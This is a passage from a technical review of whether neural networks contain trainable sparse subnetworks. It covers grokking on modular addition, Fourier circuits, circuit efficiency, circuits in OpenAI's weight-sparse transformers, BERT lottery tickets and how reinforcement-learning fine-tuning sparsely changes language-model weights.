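In a separate experiment, Minegishi and colleagues took a network that had memorised its training data, froze its weights and used edge-popup, the mask-training method described earlier, to choose which weights to keep. For comparison, they continued ordinary training with weight decay from the same point, and also tried both methods together. The table gives the average test accuracy.

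| Epochs after the start | Mask only, weights frozen | Ordinary training with weight decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 68% | 53% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 95% | 96% |
| 1,400 | 84% | 100% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

Deleting connections alone raised the memorising network to 92%, so its weights already contained a subnetwork that generalised fairly well. But earlier training may have created that subnetwork. Ordinary training from the same point reached 95% within 1,000 epochs, so the network was already close to generalising and probably contained much of the solution. Repeating the experiment with the original random weights would be a stricter test of whether the subnetwork existed before training.

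In another test, Minegishi and colleagues trained a grokked ticket that kept 19% of the network's weights, and it generalised fully without weight decay. They argue that weight decay matters because it helps training find the right structure, and is unnecessary afterwards. This result is probably their best evidence against explanations based on weight decay alone. However, the mask came from training with weight decay, so the ticket benefited from it indirectly.

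### Whether the subnetwork was there at the start

A grokked ticket consists of original weights, so in a literal sense it was always part of the network. It also fits the idea of a winning ticket, since it reaches full accuracy sooner when trained alone. The experiment leaves open whether anything distinguished those weights from the rest before training, because a mask taken after generalisation already contains information about the solution. The mask's success shows that the right structure is sufficient for fast generalisation, but not that the network contained a ready-made subnetwork before training. Evci and colleagues raised the same objection for image classifiers, where tickets tend to relearn the solution their mask came from.

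A late mask can add a lot, as Bebchuk and Shavit found on their logic task. Applying the final mask to the untrained starting weights gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 72.5% when the same mask was applied to the trained weights. Some neurons started close to detecting the right parts of the formula. Others looked equally promising early on but were discarded during training, mostly where one neuron was already detecting too many parts at once. Training therefore selected a compatible set from several candidates in the starting weights.

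More direct evidence comes from predicting the solution before training. Any random set of weights is a mixture of waves with different frequencies, and a network trained on modular addition usually relies on only three to five of them. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) fixed the starting weights of the first layer, redrew everything else 50 times, and counted how often each frequency survived training. Frequencies that started out stronger survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. When the team strengthened one frequency well above the rest before training, it survived almost every time, and when they weakened it, it rarely did.

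He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron starts with a mixture of all the frequencies, and each frequency has a phase, or offset, in the incoming and the outgoing weights. A frequency is useful when its outgoing phase is twice its incoming phase. The proof shows that the frequency with the largest starting strength and the smallest error in this phase relation grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron. The proof uses squaring in place of the usual ReLU, and in most of their experiments the network trained on every possible addition, which left no unseen examples to test generalisation.

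These results support the idea that lucky starting weights matter, without relying on a mask from a trained network. However, they affect which solution a network learns rather than whether it finds one. When p is prime, every frequency can do the same job, so a network that loses one can use another. Each winning frequency is also a wave spread over many weights rather than a sparse set of connections. The learning rule also affects the solution. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained by standard backpropagation needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy on addition modulo 31, compared with 9.3 for networks trained with a different learning rule.

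### The Fourier circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out one identifiable behaviour. Nanda and colleagues worked out the circuit for modular addition in detail. Imagine the numbers from 0 to p − 1 spaced evenly around a clock face. Adding b to a means turning the hand by b more steps, and passing the top of the clock subtracts p automatically. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle and combines them with the standard formula

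cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. It then gives each possible answer c a score equal to the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies it uses. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer is 2. The table shows why more than one frequency helps.

| Possible answers | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
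|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency separates the correct answer from the nearest wrong answers by only 0.38, while two separate them by 1.60. Extra frequencies matter even more with p = 113, where a single frequency would give the nearest wrong answers a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available frequencies. Removing any one of the five seriously harmed its performance, while removing all the other components of the output reduced the loss by 70%.

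This solution uses only five frequencies, but it isn't sparse in the sense that pruning requires, because most of the network takes part. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 responded mainly to one of those frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty, which pushes individual weights to exactly zero. They tried three strengths with three runs each, and none of the networks grokked. They suggest that the penalty concentrated the computation in too few neurons for the Fourier method to work. Grokking therefore can't simply result from a network becoming sparser. That explanation may fit the sparse parity task unusually well because eight neurons are enough to solve it.

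The two accounts also disagree on timing. Nanda and colleagues tracked the circuit by deleting the five key frequencies from the outputs and measuring how much worse the network did on its training data. By this measure, the network only memorised up to epoch 1,400, then built the circuit until epoch 9,400 and removed the memorised solution by epoch 14,000. Test accuracy jumped in the last of these stages, when the circuit was already largely complete. Minegishi and colleagues found that their masks changed most during the jump. This may be because a magnitude mask also includes the weights used for memorisation, and reveals the circuit only once those weights have shrunk.

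*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation in transformers that combine two facts to answer a question. The networks used identical paths to answer questions of the kind they were trained on, whether or not they had grokked. During the long delay, training apparently connected more memorised facts to an existing path.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that knowing the final circuit does not explain why training finds it. Some circuits have two parts that are useless without each other, so it is hard to see how gradual training could build either one first. Drawing on the lottery ticket idea, Nanda and colleagues speculated that a random network contains rough versions of many such circuits, and that training strengthens those that slightly reduce the loss. Later work on starting frequencies fits this suggestion well.

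### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a different reason for the switch. They assume that a network can learn two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. Training minimises

prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the norm of all the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit is more efficient if it gives equally confident answers with a smaller norm. Suppose the memorising circuit needs a norm of 10 and the generalising circuit a norm of 5. Their penalties are then 50α and 12.5α, so shifting from the first to the second lowers the total loss even when training accuracy is already perfect. Grokking follows if the memorising circuit is also faster to learn.

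This theory predicts that memorising is more efficient than generalising below some critical number of examples, because each new example gives the memorising circuit more to store, and so requires a larger norm, while the generalising circuit stays the same. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on every addition modulo 113 and then continuing on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The critical size did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs settled at a middling test accuracy after a delay.

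Ungrokking is hard to explain if grokking is just the discovery of a good subnetwork. These networks already had a fully trained generalising circuit, and further training dismantled it. Whether a network keeps such a circuit depends on how the circuit compares with the alternatives on the current training data.

Minegishi and colleagues present their norm control as evidence against explanations based on weight norm, but it does not test circuit efficiency. They matched the norm of the starting weights, whereas efficiency concerns the norm that each finished circuit needs. Their ticket that generalised without weight decay is also compatible with circuit efficiency, because its mask could have removed connections that the memorising circuit needed. The efficiency account is also incomplete. Some networks grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues attribute to other effects of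 training that favour small weights. They also do not explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn or how the starting weights affect which circuit appears.

### Memorisation and generalisation speeds

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat the delay as a race between two processes and measure each separately. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime and recorded how long each took to reach 99% test accuracy. They measured memorisation alone by training the same networks on an equal amount of data with random answers, so there was no rule to learn.

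A network can be large enough to memorise its training data and still generalise immediately instead of grokking. For p = 113, the random-answer experiments imply that memorisation takes about 55,000 weights, but many larger networks generalised immediately. Memorisation and generalisation both sped up as networks grew, but memorisation sped up more, and consistent grokking began near the size where memorisation became faster than generalisation. Across ten primes, the sizes predicted from this crossover and the sizes at which consistent grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the observed sizes were about 32% smaller. From the same measurements, Song and Ye predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They found five exceptions between 173 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

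A large network can therefore show a long delay even though it generalises sooner than a small one. By the fitted formula, doubling the number of weights cuts the time to generalise by more than half. This is consistent with larger networks containing more good candidate subnetworks, but it could have another explanation, and the formula doesn't include a network's initial weights.

In this race, a grokked ticket can shorten the delay by generalising sooner or by memorising more slowly, and Minegishi and colleagues found that heavier pruning did slow memorisation. Slower memorisation can't be the whole explanation, since random masks of the same size did not help and the tickets also generalised earlier in absolute terms. But the slowdown means that the ratio they used to measure the delay probably exaggerates how much the ticket's structure contributes.

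### Choosing the mask before training

The accounts are partly compatible. Starting weights could favour certain frequencies, training could build a circuit from those frequencies, and weight decay could then make that circuit dominant. The accounts differ on whether the starting weights already contain a subnetwork that would generalise quickly if trained on its own. Testing this requires a mask chosen without any information from training.

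The known solution to modular addition makes such a mask possible. Researchers could measure the strength of each frequency in an untrained network and keep the weights that best fit the strongest few. A second mask, with the same share of weights in each layer, would keep those that best fit the weakest few. Both masks would use the same knowledge of the task, so any difference between them would come from the starting weights. Researchers should also try the first mask with newly drawn weights. Shuffling that mask would show whether the layer proportions alone were responsible.

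| Which networks generalise without delay | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the mask for strong frequencies, with its original weights | The network starts with a special trainable subnetwork |
| Both frequency masks, and the first one with new weights too | The structure is enough, and the starting weights are ordinary |
| None of them | A useful mask needs information from training |

A removal test would show whether the full network depends on its ticket. Researchers would take a mask found after generalisation, delete the weights it keeps from the untrained network, and train the rest. If this network grokked about as fast as one that had lost the same number of random weights, the full network's success did not depend on that particular subnetwork. Researchers should also train each network on random answers, because a mask that only slows memorisation would make the grokking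 delay look shorter without helping the network generalise.

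## Whether the sparse circuits found in small transformers are trainable subnetworks

The Fourier circuit for modular addition involves most of a network's neurons, which makes it hard to compare with a winning ticket. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced almost all of the weights to be zero, so that the circuits would be small enough to understand. One of these circuits uses nine connections out of millions. It resembles a winning ticket, but the criteria for circuits and winning tickets are different.

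| | Circuit | Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trained values | Values from the start of training or soon after |
| What it must do | One behaviour, such as closing a string | The full network's whole task |
| Training after pruning | None | A full run |
| What replaces the missing parts | Usually their average activity | Zero |

A circuit that works perfectly may still be untrainable on its own if it needed the rest of the network to form. A ticket also doesn't need to contain any computation that a person can follow in order to train well. In the OpenAI study, either the whole sparse model or a single circuit inside it might be a ticket.

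### Training with almost all weights at zero

The models follow the design of GPT-2, and the sparsest keep about 0.1% of their weights. Gao and colleagues began training with all of the weights. After every step of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. Over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, they lowered the share of weights they kept, and then held it constant.

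The mask could keep changing even after that, because the software calculated gradients and kept Adam's running averages for all the weights, including those at zero. A zeroed weight returned whenever a single update made it larger than the smallest weight still in use.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Change from the step | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
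| After the step | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| After keeping the largest two | 0.49 | 0 | −0.04 |

The final mask is therefore a product of training, as in dynamic sparse training. These models' success does not show that a network this sparse can train with a fixed mask, or that the final mask would have worked from the start. Their success fits the view that trainable subnetworks form during training, but does not test it.

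It is also unclear how much the models needed the long period with spare weights. Tightening the limit gradually helped substantially, but when Gao and colleagues instead removed most of the weights within the first few steps, the models reached a similar test loss. A mask that can change, guided by gradients for every weight, may therefore matter more than a long dense phase.

When the team enlarged a model but kept the same number of nonzero weights, the model predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. They point out that a larger model has more places to put each weight, so its mask can hold more information. By the calculation used earlier for ResNet-20, a mask can hold at most 8.1 bits per kept weight when 1% of the weights remain, and 11.4 bits when 0.1% remain. The team's result is consistent with the argument in *No Free Prune* that a mask chosen with data adds to a network's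 capacity, although nobody measured how much information these masks held.

### Extracting a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations of a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still choose correctly.

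They describe the model as a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its results. Here, a channel is a single position in such a list. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The extraction works as follows:

1. Freeze the trained weights and give every node a score between −1 and 1. Keep the nodes with positive scores.
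2. Fix each of the other nodes at its average activity over the training text. This is called mean ablation.
3. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to lower the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept.
4. Find the smallest number of nodes that brings the task loss to 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Step 3 uses an approximate gradient, much like the one in edge-popup. The same mask applies to every prompt and every position in it.

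Mean ablation fixes a node's activity at its average across tokens. If a node has an activity of 4 on a quarter of tokens and 0 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 1 on every token. Later layers still receive an average input from the node, but that input no longer depends on the text.

At every level of task loss the team tried, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models that predicted code equally well. The extraction shows that a circuit is sufficient for its task, since everything outside it is held constant. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, the team ablated only its nodes, and performance on the task became much worse.

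However, counting edges favours sparse models. Ten neurons that each take input from the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model, but would have one on average if 1% of the weights remained at random positions. Some of the sixteenfold difference could therefore come from sparse models having fewer weights throughout, rather than from simpler computation. Counting nodes avoids this problem, and Drori (2026) did so on three language tasks in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The advantage seems to be real, but its size depends on whether one counts edges or nodes.

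### Closing strings

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its first layer contains two important neurons. One is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates which kind was used.

A later attention head uses these two signals to choose the closing mark. The first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The head copies values mostly from tokens whose keys match the current token's query, which is nearly constant. Suppose the query times the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at three other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%, of the head's attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 at the other tokens, the head outputs 0.98 or −0.98, and the sign determines the closing mark.

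The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think that someone could have found the circuit by following connections, without examples of the task. They doubt that this would work for their other two circuits. They picked all three for their apparent simplicity, so these are probably among the easiest circuits in the models to understand. They spent about a day on each and removed some unnecessary nodes by hand.

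### Counting brackets

Another task is to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages over the context, giving every token about the same weight, so its output is roughly the share of tokens that are opening brackets. A second head applies a threshold, making the model predict two closing brackets if this share is high enough.

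This explanation predicts mistakes, because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the depth of the list. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket (wrong) |
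| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |

The full sparse model made both of the mistakes that Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit. This is stronger evidence than the low task loss, because the predictions were about how the unpruned model would behave on inputs that were not used to extract the circuit. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so the dense models may use a similar method.

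### Whether a pruned circuit does what the model does

A circuit is faithful if it produces its answers in the same way as the full model, which good performance does not guarantee. Edge-popup finds accurate image classifiers in networks with random weights, so a search over masks can create a computation that the original network never performed. Extracting a circuit from a trained model could also create such a computation.

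Drori found several cases of this in two-layer models trained on simple stories. In the clearest case, the original task was easy: predict "he" or "she" from a name earlier in the sentence. Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Extraction still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense was at least harder to fit. But there are more than 10⁷⁸ ways to keep 30 nodes from a model with 5,000, and the task only requires sorting ten names into two groups.

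Parts of the model also changed their role after pruning. One attention head concentrated on the name in the full model but gave equal weight to every token in the pruned circuit. The circuit worked only because the remaining value nodes were nearly inactive on tokens other than names. Another node was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit, so labelling it from its behaviour in the circuit would have misdescribed the full model.

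A third test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the correct pronoun matches the first name. In the examples used for extraction, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the extraction with 100 different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these produced circuits that used only the second rule, which always fails when both names have the same gender. The full model chose correctly on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have relied on that rule.

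Normalisation layers partly explain why such small circuits perform so well. When pruning removes most of the internal signals, these layers amplify the rest. When Drori fixed the layers' scaling at the full model's values, circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. These larger circuits behaved more like the full model in one case but less like it in another, so amplification is not the only reason that circuits behave differently from the full model.

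These results don't directly refute the OpenAI circuits. Drori set missing nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average (mean ablation), but later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Drori's criticism also concerns the extraction method, not sparse training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node's activity with its activity on other, randomly chosen text. In early experiments, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass.

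Another remedy is to vary which nodes are removed. Suppose two nodes outside the circuit add 5 and −5 to the score of an answer. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so they look irrelevant, but removing only one changes it greatly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a standard for components of a model's weights that would catch this. The model's output should stay the same under any combination of ablations of the unimportant components. There are too many combinations to test, so the method samples some at random and searches for others that change the output most.

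Even a circuit that passes may not be the only one that does. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness as when two different circuits both preserve a model's accuracy on a task to within a small tolerance. In the strong form, the two circuits share few of their edges. Where this happens, finding a circuit does not identify a single part of the network responsible for the behaviour.

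### Single weights

One way around the problem is to remove a single weight and leave the rest of the model intact. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for a sample of weights in four models. For each weight, they found the places in a text where removing it changed the model's predictions most, then had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered when the current token was "import" or "from".

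To check a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function applied, and also did the reverse. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the model's loss from 2.0000 to 2.0100. If keeping the weight only where the function applies gives a loss of 2.0010, the description accounts for 90% of the effect. If keeping it only where the function doesn't apply gives a loss of 2.0095, those places account for 5%. A description passes if the first figure is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the function applies to no more than half of the text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose descriptions passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

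| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same text. On a simpler version of the test, using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The results are still good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights more specialised, and they do not depend on the extraction method that Drori criticised.

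### Rewinding a circuit

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results of rewinding and retraining a circuit from a weight-sparse transformer, so it is unknown whether these circuits, or the sparse models that contain them, are winning tickets.

The closest experiment comes from Bebchuk and Shavit, whose toy networks for logical formulas are also simple enough to interpret. They trained a network with 32 hidden neurons, chose half of its first-layer weights to keep, reset them and trained again. They compared the result with a random mask of the same size and a smaller dense network with the same number of weights.

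| Hidden layer | First-layer weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, no mask | 256 | 70.7% |
| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 73.6% |
| 32 neurons, ticket reset to the start | 256 | 76.7% |
| 32 neurons, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 256 | 76.9% |
| 32 neurons, no mask | 512 | 77.1% |

The ticket nearly matched the full network. It rebuilt 53% of the full network's detectors, which are patterns of four signs in the weights, on the same neurons, compared with 20% for the random mask. In the places where the ticket eventually formed a detector, 69% of the starting patterns had at most one wrong sign, compared with 55% for the random mask. So the ticket's mask selected places that were already close to useful, but training still had to complete them. Bebchuk and Shavit warn against treating a ticket as "a finished sparse circuit already sitting in the initial weights". The comparison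 with the random mask did not pair the ticket's mask with new weights, so it doesn't show how much the original values contributed.

The same test is feasible for a small transformer. Drori's sparse models have around a million nonzero weights or fewer, and the training code is public. Researchers would save the starting weights and some early checkpoints, train a sparse model, fix its final mask, rewind the surviving weights to their saved values, and train again on the same text. They would also train the masked network from new starting weights and train versions with the mask shuffled, as Kuhn and colleagues did for image classifiers.

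If the sparse model trained well from its original initial weights but not from new ones, it would be a winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense. If it trained well only when its weights were rewound to a later checkpoint, that would support the view that trainable subnetworks form early in training. If it trained equally well from new weights, the pattern of connections would be enough to make it trainable. If it failed in every case, that would suggest that the model needed a changing mask to learn.

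Researchers could also use a readable model to learn how a ticket succeeds. In image classifiers, they have to infer from predictions and error barriers whether a ticket returns to its old solution. In a readable model, they could look for the string-closing circuit and see whether it reappeared in the same neurons, moved to others or was replaced by a different method.

Rewinding a single circuit would give results that are harder to interpret. A network of nine connections trained only to close strings might succeed from many random starts, in which case its original weights would not be special. It might also fail because one weight began with the wrong sign, as in the earlier one-neuron example. Researchers would need to fix the missing nodes at zero or at their averages from the rewinding point, because averages from the trained model would leak information about the solution. They would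 also need a circuit that had passed a strict faithfulness test, since an artifact of the extraction would reveal little about how the model learned.

### Cost and scale

Sparse models of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Scattered zeros keep a graphics processor from using its fastest circuits, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits provide about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip provides about 60 trillion. The training method also calculates gradients for all the weights set to zero. Many neurons stop responding to any input, which wastes more computation.

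Gao and colleagues found it hard to scale models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping their circuits readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, still lists this as a challenge. Training on more text does not solve it, because doing so improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

Pruning an existing model takes much less compute, but it may not bring the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a trained vision transformer to 30% and 10% of its weights, retrained it, and extracted circuits for 100 image classes. Zhang limited amplification by the normalisation layers and compared circuits that reproduced their own models equally well. Circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average in the dense model, and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the models pruned with the main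 method. The pruned models' circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because the models themselves did.

This suggests that a model has to learn under a tight sparsity limit to develop small circuits, and that deleting weights after training does not reorganise its computation. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang studied images and kept a share of the weights at least 100 times that in OpenAI's sparsest models. A rewound ticket would be a useful intermediate case, since its mask comes from a dense model but its weights learn under that mask.

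### Connections to dense models

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use them to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and linked the two with bridges. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps, one from the dense model's activity at a given layer to the sparse model's, and one back. Training penalized differences from the dense model's usual output, including when the computation began in one model and finished in the other.

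They then changed a single channel in the sparse model and carried the change across a bridge to the dense model. For a string that opened with a double quotation mark, they moved the channel for quotation type towards its value for a single mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that identifies lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect.

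This is evidence that the two models represent some of the same information, but not that the dense model contains the sparse circuit as a subnetwork. Training deliberately aligned the models, and a bridge can combine many dense channels into one sparse channel, whereas a mask can only keep or delete existing components. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares circuits more directly, before and after further training to make dense models' attention sparse. The important attention connections overlapped more than chance would predict, but only to a limited extent. The extra training apparently created new pathways as well as removing weak ones.

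*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each dense weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices, A and B, instead of training a sparse model from scratch. This inserts a layer of new units between the inputs and outputs, each with only a few connections on either side, and these units become the parts of a circuit. A dense matrix can therefore have a sparse description even if deleting its own weights would ruin it.

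They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model that had the same number of nonzero weights but was trained to be sparse from the start.

| Method | Tokens used | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition only | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposition, then fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from the start | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

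The token counts overstate the saving because they leave out GPT-2's original training. Both models had about 32% as many weights as the dense matrices, far more than OpenAI's sparsest models keep. On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two methods were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit did almost no harm to the model trained to be sparse but did harm the decomposed model.

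During fine-tuning, Yan and colleagues fixed the positions of the nonzero weights and adjusted only their values. A fixed sparse pattern can therefore train well when it inherits values from a finished model, much as in ordinary pruning and retraining. This pattern cannot be a lottery ticket in the usual sense, because the new units did not exist when GPT-2 began training and so have no earlier values to return to. One version of the method works from a model's weights alone, without any text. Researchers could apply it to checkpoints saved throughout training to see when a circuit's connections first appear, which Yan and colleagues leave to future work.

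## Whether large pretrained language models contain one special subnetwork or many

Most language models in use are trained in two stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and fine-tuning adapts it to particular tasks. If fine-tuning counts as the training run, the starting weights are the pretrained ones. These already hold what the model has learned, so a subnetwork that trains well from them can't owe its success to lucky random starting values. The question is then whether fine-tuning depends on one particular small set of weights or would work with many different sets.

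Researchers have used masks in two ways to study this question. Some set the weights outside the mask to zero, as in ordinary pruning. Others freeze those weights at their pretrained values.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Fourth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained value | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Start of fine-tuning, other weights removed | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
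| Start of fine-tuning, other weights frozen | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

In both versions, only the first and fourth weights can change, but the frozen version starts as the complete model, while the pruned one lacks half of its weights. Freezing is therefore a much easier test, and a subnetwork that passes it is not a ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense.

### Tickets in BERT

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) pruned BERT, an early language model with 110 million weights that learned by filling in hidden words. They ran iterative magnitude pruning on each task, removing 10% of the remaining weights per round and resetting the rest to their pretrained values. Depending on the task, the subnetworks performed as well as the full model with between 60% and 10% of the weights remaining.

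| Task | Weights remaining | Full BERT | Pruned mask, pretrained weights | Random mask, pretrained weights | Pruned mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? | 10% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 30% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 60% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 |

Here both the mask and the weights mattered a lot. Rewinding the weights to a point partway through fine-tuning gave no notable benefit, probably because pretraining had already done what the early training steps do in an image classifier. This fits the view that trainable subnetworks form during training.

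Most masks worked well only on the task that produced them. The exception was the mask from the pretraining task of filling in hidden words. With 30% of the weights remaining, it did as well on every other task as that task's own mask. BERT therefore has at least one broadly useful subnetwork, though the experiment doesn't show that it is the only one. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tried both magnitude pruning of single weights and structured pruning, which removed whole attention heads and layers. Chen and colleagues report that with structured pruning, the "good" and "bad" subnetworks performed about equally well. Image classifiers show the same split between structured and unstructured pruning.

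### What reinforcement learning changes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from some other source. Reinforcement learning instead trains it on its own answers, making those that earn a high reward more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program sets the reward by checking the answer, for example by comparing the last line of a maths solution with the known result or by running tests on code. The most common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and gives answer i the weight

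(Rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where Rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer then gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the first and away from the others.

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most of a language model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, including some trained on human preferences instead of verifiable rewards. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, reinforcement learning changed between 4% and 31.5% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% or more. The weights changed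 by reinforcement learning were in nearly every layer.

They then returned to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed, with the rest frozen. In two experiments, the resulting model scored slightly higher than the fully trained one (41.9% against 40.3%, and 72.2% against 69.8%). More than 90% of its weights ended within 0.00001 of the fully trained values, and all ended within 0.0001. Mukherjee and colleagues consider this stronger than a lottery ticket, because the subnetwork reproduces the model itself as well as its accuracy. But the match within 0.0001 proves little, because at their learning rate of 0.0000005, Adam needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move a weight that far, and many weights may never have done so in either run. They also needed the full run to identify which weights to train, and they had no control that trained a different set of weights.

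If a model had one special subnetwork, separate training runs should change the same weights. The table gives the share of each run's changed weights that the other run also changed.

| What differed between the runs | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% and 60.6% | 36.7% and 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% |

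The overlap is well above chance, but two runs that differed only in their random seed still disagreed on about 40% of the weights.

### The effect of rounding

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Language models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost. For a weight of 0.02, the change has to be at least about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, one step of Adam is about 26 times too small.

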